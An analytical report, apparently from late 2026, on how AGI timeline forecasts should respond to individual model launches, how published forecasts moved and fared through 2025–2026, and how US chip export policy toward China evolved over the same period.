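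People can also misjudge what a trend implies. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts and found that he had misread early gains on hard tests. He came to think a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who misses this will see small early gains as a disappointment and later ones as a sudden acceleration, even if AI has improved steadily.

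The name GPT-5 raised expectations without making the model any better or worse. Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, thought the model continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years, and attributed the backlash partly to OpenAI calling it "5" rather than something like 4.6. The name may still have been somewhat informative, since a company that uses such a valuable name for a refinement may have nothing much stronger ready to sell. That is some evidence about the following few months, but very little about 2030.

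The botched launch is even weaker evidence, because a router can break on launch day whether AGI is five years away or fifty. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece from Bloomberg Government, treated the launch as a reason to doubt AGI. It also argued that a company that can't manage a product launch shouldn't be trusted with AGI. That is a better argument, but it becomes more pressing if AGI is close.

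Companies also choose what to release. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's post about GPT-5, on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, put pressure on Anthropic's prices or avoid alarming the public. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company with an exceptional model for coding and research might not want to give rivals access to it.

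Suppose, in the invented example, that the company keeps half of its spectacular models private. The chance that the public sees only an incremental model rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if AGI is near, and from 0.7 to 0.85 if it isn't. The forecaster then ends at 27% instead of 23%. Adjusting for unreleased models in this way is reasonable for one company's launch, but less convincing when several competing companies all release modest models over a long period, because each has a strong incentive to sell something better than the others.

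Repetition can make weak evidence seem strong. After David Sacks posted on X about the leading models' similar scores, Marginal Revolution reprinted his argument, Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported it as news the next day, and Transformer quoted it critically. Someone who saw it in all four places had still seen only one argument. If the forecaster in the example multiplied the odds by 0.71 four times, the probability would fall to 10%, although a single launch justified a fall only to 23%. Sayash Kapoor's tests at Princeton did add evidence, because his team had run the models itself.

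### Conservation of expected evidence

These adjustments could become excuses for ignoring every disappointment. Probability theory sets a limit on that, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Before people see a piece of evidence, the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards must equal their present belief. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

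P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

In the invented example, the forecaster put the probability of an incremental flagship at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 64%, and that of a spectacular one at 36%. An incremental model lowers the forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 to 23%, and a spectacular one would have raised it to 42%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each launch, is the forecaster's original 30%.

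Anyone who would have shortened their AGI timeline after an impressive GPT-5 should have lengthened it somewhat after a disappointing one. The two changes need not be equal. Someone almost certain that GPT-5 would disappoint should have changed their timeline very little when it did, but a lot if it had been spectacular.

The rule also limits how far anyone could move in the other direction. A fall from 30% to 1% makes sense only if the forecaster had thought a disappointment was at most 71% likely. Above that, even complete certainty about AGI after a spectacular launch could not have balanced the fall. With the numbers in the last row of the first table, the forecaster would have had to be ready to jump to 58% after a spectacular launch. People who said that GPT-5 had ruled out imminent AGI should be able to say that they would have made a similar jump.

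Yudkowsky's historical example is a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee described how accusers treated a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but also a virtuous one, because they believed witches pretended to be good.

Some arguments for chip controls come close to treating opposite outcomes as support for the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation held that DeepSeek's success reinforced the case for controls. If so, a failure by DeepSeek should have weakened the case, but supporters of the controls didn't treat it that way. In August 2025, Transformer cited reports that DeepSeek had run into trouble training R1's successor on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Mowshowitz used the delay to argue that controls were vital. He was consistent, because he had never thought R1 was a sign that China had caught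 up. But if a camp counts both DeepSeek's success and its failure as support for controls, its case can't rest on either. The camp may still be right about controls for other reasons, such as the number of chips that advanced AI requires.

Sacks's post does better on this test because he accepted that the situation could change. By his reasoning, a model that pulled far ahead of the others would be evidence for a takeoff.

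### When one launch justifies a large change

A launch can show that a new way of training models works. Before o1, outsiders had little evidence that teaching a model to reason at length would improve its results. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, and Wildeford described its results as well beyond what people had anticipated. A forecaster who had expected progress to stall once larger models stopped helping had good reason to revise their forecast substantially then. But Wildeford also found the release slow and underwhelming compared with the demonstration, so the forecaster should have waited for the release before making part of that revision.

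A launch can also show that a method has stopped working. Newport argued that companies turned to tuning their existing models because the gains from bigger initial training runs had faltered. The best evidence for this would be a model that used far more computing power than its predecessor but was hardly better. GPT-4.5 fit that description better than GPT-5, for which OpenAI probably used less computing power than it did for GPT-4.5.

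Impressive launches can mislead people too. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 represented six months of progress in three on the company's own capabilities index. He found this shocking because AGI would have arrived in half the time if that pace had continued. Two months later, with Anthropic's next model, progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin thought the jump most likely happened because Mythos was much larger than its predecessors, though he acknowledged that two data points couldn't settle the question.

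Very short timelines deserve the largest changes, because they imply that dramatic progress should already be visible. In another invented example, the forecaster divides the 30% by date:

| Arrival of AGI | Before | Chance of an incremental flagship | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 5% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Later, but by 2030 | 25% | 0.6 | 23% |
| After 2030 or never | 70% | 0.7 | 76% |

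One disappointing model almost rules out AGI within two years but only lowers the probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 24%. If Krishnan meant "within two years" by "imminent", his claim was much easier to defend, but it would offer little support for a chip policy meant to last for years.

Greenblatt reasoned about real data in a similar way. He thought AI might begin to speed up its own development substantially once it could complete one-month tasks 80% of the time. To reach that point by the start of 2028, time horizons would have to double every 96 days. He expected them to double about every 170 days, which put the milestone four years away, and he gave the 2028 date only a 25% chance. He also expected it to take well over a year after that for AI to do all of a research engineer's work, and perhaps another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Because the earliest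 dates left so little time to spare, an ordinary year of progress lowered their odds much more than those of later dates. He roughly halved his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years, but hardly changed his estimate for 2033.

Greenblatt explained in a reply to readers that most of this revision came from the whole of 2025, and that GPT-5 mainly prompted him to write it down. Small changes can add up to a large one. Five separate disappointments, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.71, would lower the forecaster's probability from 30% to 7%. This calculation assumes that each disappointment adds new evidence, which a weak model from a fifth company might do but a fifth article about GPT-5 would not.

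Later events illustrated why forecasters should keep some probability on outcomes that look unlikely. Wiblin recalled that people were very pessimistic about AI in October 2025, and that many programmers changed their minds within two months, after trying Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved the problems that were supposed to be holding AI back. By November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, much closer to the pace Greenblatt had thought unlikely than to the one he had expected. A forecaster who had dropped to 1% after GPT-5 would have needed evidence favoring the outcome by 42 to 1 to return to 30%.

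### Which changes matter for decisions

A justified change in a forecast may still not affect what anyone should do. People often summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Greenblatt has argued that moderate differences in the median, such as six years versus 15, matter little for decisions. He thought the chance of AGI within about three years mattered more. He wrote that people should potentially change their strategy substantially if the probability that AI research will be fully automated in that time rises from 20% to 50%.

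In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord showed how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to its median. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work was 2030. Ord calculated that the forecast implied a 28% chance of such AI during the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for 2030 would ignore the 28% chance that such AI would arrive while it was in office. If the current term ended without it, and nothing else had changed, the chance for the next term would rise from 35% to 49%. Ord expected many people to instead treat a missed date as proof that the forecasters had been wrong.

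A fall from 30% to 23% therefore gives a government little reason to stop preparing for AGI. Ord said ministers who pick whichever timeline they like from the plausible range are like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

Greenblatt was writing mainly about work to reduce the risks from AI, and his point doesn't fully apply to chip exports because the effects of export controls change over time. Ord warned that if transformative AI arrives only in 2035, the controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to develop its own chips. He wrote that the White House had considered this when drafting the controls but had focused on shorter timelines. A median of 15 years instead of six could change the case for controls even if the chance of AGI within three years stayed the same. Officials need to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive before Chinese chipmakers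 catch up, and GPT-5 provided no evidence about when they would catch up.

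## What forecasters recorded before and after the launches

Several forecasters published dated AGI estimates during 2025, so readers can check how the estimates moved around each launch. The most detailed record comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* and belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group's January 2026 post, lists their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a separate question about when someone will announce the first general AI system.

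| Date of estimate | Latest launch | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | o3 demonstration | 2027 | 2032 | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | R1 | 2028 | | |
| April 2025 | R1 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | o3 release | | 2033 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | End of 2029 | | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2030 | January 2035 | November 2033 |

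### Estimates during 2025

Kokotajlo moved his median forecast later by one year in the weeks after R1's release, when many commentators were treating the model as a sign of rapid progress. He did not cite R1 as a reason. He mainly credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between high test scores and real programming work, and suspected that slower gains from initial training had shaped his intuitions.

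*AI 2027* came out on 3 April and o3 on 16 April, so there is no estimate from either man in the weeks just after o3's release. Lifland next changed his estimate in July, before GPT-5 came out, when he added two years. He attributed the change to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to evidence that AI could slow developers down.

Kokotajlo gave his August estimate after GPT-5's release, but he did so while endorsing Ryan Greenblatt's post about the whole year. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research at about 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to about 15% and 45%. He still expected AI to improve at roughly the pace of the previous two years.

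On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved 28 months later over the year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributed the wider change of mood to several technical disappointments. Training on mathematics and coding had not made models much better at practical jobs such as organising an event. More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and the world had too few chips to keep extending that time. He thought the story that GPT-5 had shown the end of progress circulated mostly among journalists and academics, and had little to do with why forecasters changed their dates. This was his impression, not a survey result.

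These records can't show how much any one launch affected forecasts. The two Metaculus forecasts were recorded a year apart, and R1, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out in between. The forecasters also chose to take part, and people who forecast AGI in their spare time may differ from other experts.

The forecasts are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt the day before giving his August estimate, and later used a slower growth rate in one of his models partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions. Metaculus users list a post by the AI Futures Project among the reasons to expect AGI sooner.

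### Why the dates differ so much

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. In the survey's eighth round, most experts expected AGI before 2100, and their median year was 2050, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. The survey's definition of AGI partly explains the late date. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale to the public and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

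A company could automate its own AI research, and gain whatever lead that brings, years before meeting this standard. The panel's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2030 therefore conflict less than they appear to, although the different definitions probably don't explain the whole 20-year gap.

The Institute's superforecasters came to expect AI to be more important. In the first round, the largest group, 38%, thought AI would most likely be the technology of the decade. By the eighth, the largest group, 43%, thought it would most likely be the technology of the century.

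### The reversal in 2026

Wiblin finished his explanation of the longer timelines in January 2026, just as opinion was turning back toward shorter ones. He later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. The estimate for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in late February. By early December it was 29 April 2030, 15 months earlier than at the start of 2025.

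The AI Futures Project tracked a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he made a judgement call to cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

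By August his median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that Lifland's median was January 2030 and that he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. Their medians were more than two years apart, even though they worked together and shared their evidence.

In comments under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt first placed his estimates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, he decided they were close to Lifland's, and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

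The biggest revision came on 10 November, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

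The reported speed-up is a much better reason for a large revision than one product launch, because it is what the forecasts are about, but it depends heavily on one report about one company. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its forecasts also assume that nobody, including governments and companies, deliberately slows AI down.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

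Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030, but many forecasters also predicted test results and revenue, which can be checked sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared these predictions with 18 months of results. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
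|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
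| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. The faster progress since 2024 continued, but he explained that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether it would, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

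Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a stake in this result. But he was grading numbers people had written down in advance, and he reported one forecast of his own that may prove too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. They were more wrong about what AI could do and how much people would pay for it than about how quickly it would change the economy.

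Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey that asked for test scores at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. The best score when they answered was 55%, and o3 raised it to 71.7%, half of the gain they had predicted for the year. Anyone who expected the next models to bring similar jumps on that test was too optimistic. So people did not underestimate everything in 2025, though they did underestimate how long the fast trend would continue.

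Greenblatt's August forecast has the same flaw. He expected time horizons to reach two weeks around the start of 2028, which at his expected pace means one week in mid-2027. Models reached one week about eight months earlier than that, though on METR's revised tasks.

### The plateau, the close race and imminent AGI

The prediction that AI capabilities would level off after GPT-5 failed. According to Wiblin, scores, time horizons and revenue all kept growing quickly, and Epoch AI's combined index showed no slowdown by July 2026. Gary Marcus had dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction about AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", but Todd recounts that by October 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other important open problems.

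Marcus's claim that progress from scaling had decisively slowed was wrong too. The jump with Anthropic's Mythos probably came from the model's larger size, and Wiblin credited the improvement in coding agents in late 2025 to companies applying more data and computing power to existing methods.

David Sacks's main claim, that no company was running away with the lead, still held in early December 2026. Anthropic had the most revenue and led on some tests of office work, while OpenAI had solved the Millennium Prize problem. But METR has since found signs at Anthropic of the self-improvement that Sacks associated with a takeoff. This could end the close race unless Anthropic's rivals are speeding up as much, which METR's estimate doesn't show because it covers only Anthropic.

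Sriram Krishnan was right that AGI was not imminent if he meant within a year. AI still struggled with long, messy jobs in mid-2026. Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where an AI handled the hiring, ordering and permits. The café stayed open, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the AI sometimes forgot to order the day's food. On a new test built from month-long office projects, Anthropic's best model met every requirement only about 3% of the time.

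If Krishnan meant that officials could ignore AGI for the rest of the decade, his claim looks much weaker than it did in August 2025, because the Metaculus date is now less than three and a half years away. That date can't prove him wrong, since it is only a forecast and the same forecasters moved it by years in both directions within two years.

### Short timelines under the same rule

Some predictions of very fast progress failed too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code, not only Anthropic's, within months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks the prediction as missed. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems. Even at the company most likely to prove Amodei right, AI's share of the code had grown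 more slowly than he predicted and was still below 90% well over a year later.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast AI research is moving. Anthropic said that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, but Wiblin doubted that even unlimited free code would double the speed of research.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman also made predictions that the scorecard marks as missed. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five predictions settled by August 2026, the only one marked correct was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Because the scorecard deliberately collects the loudest predictions, its low success rate is weak evidence about more careful forecasters. Todd found that AI executives were only slightly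 too optimistic overall, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Jack Clark forecast "powerful AI" by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. Anthropic's official forecast, which it gave the White House in March 2025, was slightly looser. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the company expected such AI in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has arguably passed the required level in mathematics, but it hasn't in most other fields. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues still placed the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Clark's forecast will probably prove wrong, but it looks likely to be off by less than the forecasts of people who called such timelines disproven.

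*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it presented 2027 as the most likely year, not the median. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%. SWE-bench scores had grown more slowly than predicted, and revenue had grown faster. The scenario's largest company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

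The scenario did worse on China. It had Beijing bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and making a major push for computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said this did not seem to have happened. The forecasters still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, though they did not claim to know. They put Chinese models about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, but suspected the true gap was larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos. Events have so far supported arguments for chip controls that rely on fast American progress more than those that assume a centralised Chinese race to AGI.

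## White House export decisions and the case for selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration was changing what American companies could sell abroad while forecasters were moving their AGI dates earlier and later. Officials explained these decisions mainly by citing Chinese chipmakers, trade, relations with other countries or national security. They rarely mentioned how fast AI was improving, and their public explanations did not rely on a date for AGI.

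### From the H20 ban to the 15% deal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. DeepSeek's release of R1 three months earlier may have made officials more willing to act, but they could have given the same reason without it.

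On 13 May, the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the framework would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. The administration was loosening the rules for most of the world while taking a hard line on China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw the withdrawal and Trump's AI deals with Gulf states as early signs of a shift from restricting exports to promoting them.

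The line on China softened in mid-July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Officials gave several reasons:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 15 July that the US wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, reported. The stack is the combination of chips, software and models that developers build on. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and told CNBC that the US should stay one step ahead of what China could build, according to Quartz.
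- Lutnick also linked the sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025).
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted this in a letter of protest.

Lutnick's and Bessent's claims about the chips are hard to reconcile. If Huawei already had an equivalent, the H20 was not ahead of Chinese chips, and Chinese developers had little reason to become dependent on it. The Democrats concluded that the administration had misled the public about its motives in either April or July. The magnet deal explains the timing better than either claim, since Lutnick and Bessent identified no change in Huawei's chips or developers' habits during those three months.

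Eight days after Lutnick's interview, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan called a failure to meet foreign demand for AI "an unforced error" that would drive countries to America's rivals. It also described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security, and recommended using location checks to detect chips in countries that weren't supposed to have them. Officials could reconcile this position with selling the H20 to China only by treating the chip as too weak to count as advanced computing power.

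The same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages that include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The government helps sell the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Transformer reported that White House technology staff had not vetted the proposal and that some officials were considering resigning over it. Trump then said he might also accept a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The revenue gave the government a new reason to approve sales but did not make them safer, because it did not change what a Chinese company could do with an H20.

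### The H200 rule

According to JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% fee. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the chip Lutnick had called fourth best. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that controls should evolve with technology, but he did not say which changes in technology had made the H200 safe to sell. He also said that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

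The rule that followed in January, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets conditions for a case-by-case review:

- The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 (the H200 scores 15,832) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- It must already be on sale in the US.
- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
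- Total shipments to China must be no more than half of those to customers in the US.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

BIS wrote that these conditions were partly meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed America's. That is a much weaker aim than preserving a large lead, which is what the restriction camp wants. The cap also applies to each product separately. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China, no matter how many AMD chips Chinese companies were buying.

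On 14 January the White House imposed a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Chips made in Taiwan must enter the US for testing before they go to China, which lets the government collect the tariff when they arrive.

### Tighter controls and larger sales in late 2026

By November 2026, officials were writing "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", as an executive order required. The new term covers all AI, so the change is not evidence that they expected AGI soon.

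That month's remote-access rule contains the clearest reference to what AI can do. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials argued that Chinese companies could use rented American chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. They exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use because these did not pose the same threat. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of smuggling. It exempts companies with American headquarters or parent companies if they meet reporting requirements.

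These arguments apply to models well short of AGI, and growing capabilities may not have prompted the rule. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just left his post as Nvidia's chief executive and soon returned. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and repeated that the US wanted the whole world to adopt American technology.

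Four days after the rule took effect, the administration agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centres there, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

The exports programme has moved more slowly. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that the programme had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials had expected. Officials also warned that they had too few staff. The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, almost 16 months after Trump's order. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the groups get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, according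 to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

These numbers show that companies want government help, but not that the programme has increased exports. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so another foreign contract would be weak evidence that the programme had worked. A contract that it won from a Chinese competitor because of an American loan would be much better evidence.

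### The market-share argument

Supporters of exporting American AI start from the close race between AI companies. David Sacks argued in August 2025 that no company can pull far ahead of the others. If so, a lead of a few months is worth little, and the US may gain more from having other countries build on its technology. But while a close race makes a technical lead less valuable, it is not evidence of how valuable market share is.

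In July, Sacks compared American AI to the dollar, according to Financial News. The dollar gives Washington influence partly because so many banks need access to it and Washington can cut them off. But a chip keeps working after it is sold. The US can refuse to supply replacements, but a buyer who expects that can stockpile chips or look for another supplier. A company that rents computing power from an American data centre is in a weaker position because its access can end at once. Sacks's comparison therefore fits cloud services better than chip sales.

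Lutnick's argument about addiction depends on how hard it is to switch to other chips. Developers commonly write AI software with CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia designed for its own chips. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that software. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia after it struggled to train a model on Huawei's chips, which suggests that switching is difficult in practice.

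Beijing can still decide to forgo American chips despite the drawbacks. TechRadar reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting and tightened restrictions on H20 purchases. When BIS eased the H200 rules the following January, Roy noted that Sacks was saying China had rejected the chip and outfoxed the American strategy. Lutnick had said on television that the plan was to make China dependent on American technology, and such a plan works badly once the rival knows about it.

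Dependence on American chips also differs from dependence on American AI. Huang told reporters in July 2025 that every civil model should run best on American technology. By that standard, a hospital in Africa that runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips counts as an American success, even though it depends on a Chinese company for the model. Two months earlier, BIS had warned about the use of American chips to run Chinese models.

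Another argument is that foreign sales pay for American research. Nvidia said in August 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy, according to Fortune (2025). Its sales to customers with billing addresses in China were $2.8 billion in the latest quarter, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier. How much research the lost sales would have funded depends on whether Nvidia had chips to spare, because when chips are scarce it can sell them to other customers for a similar price.

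The January rule partly deals with this by forbidding exports that would delay American orders, but it does not protect customers elsewhere. If a sale to China displaces one to, say, France, Nvidia earns about the same and a Chinese company gets the chip. The government's 25% share, or $250 million of every $1 billion in sales, also reduces the money available for research.

The export camp's last argument is that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers if the US refuses to sell. This is most convincing for countries such as Qatar, which have money but no chip industry. The Action Plan made the same argument about allies and partners.

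China's case is different because it has its own chipmakers and wants them to succeed whatever Washington does. Huang has long argued that American controls help those companies by keeping competitors out. But Beijing limited H200 imports after Washington approved them, so it was willing to protect its chipmakers itself. Huang's argument also depends on China having enough good chips to replace American ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick in July that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make.

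### Who owns and uses the chips

Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that the advantage comes from owning and using computing power, not from manufacturing it. Chinese companies train and run their models best on American chips, so a large American share of the Chinese market can help China compete.

A hypothetical example shows how American companies' market share in China can grow while the US lead in computing power shrinks. Suppose the US has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, two of them from American chips. Nvidia then asks to sell China another 10 units.

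| Decision | Extra units from Chinese chipmakers | China's total | American-made share | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 20% | 10 to 1 |
| Refuse | 10 | 20 | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| Approve | 0 | 20 | 60% | 5 to 1 |
| Approve | 10 | 30 | 40% | 3.3 to 1 |

The export camp implicitly compares the second row with the third. China ends up with the same amount of computing power in both, and the only difference is whether American or Chinese companies get the money, so by that comparison selling is clearly better for the US. The restriction camp compares the first row with the third, and by that comparison selling triples America's market share but halves its lead.

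The fourth row matters if Beijing ensures that Chinese companies buy everything China's chipmakers can produce. American chips then add to the Chinese supply without replacing any of it. Beijing's import limits make this more plausible than the alternative in the second row, in which Chinese factories have spare capacity that they use only when the US refuses to sell. But if those factories would expand much more without American competition, refusing to sell now could do the US more harm later. The releases of R1 and GPT-5 are not evidence of how much the factories could expand, because that depends on manufacturing.

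The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) tried to address both concerns in an August letter to Lutnick. It proposed selling China only chips slightly better than those China could make in large numbers, and capping the country's total computing power at 10% of America's. This would give Chinese developers a reason to keep using American chips without letting China catch up. The cap would be hard to enforce, however, because nobody outside China knows exactly how much computing power the country has.

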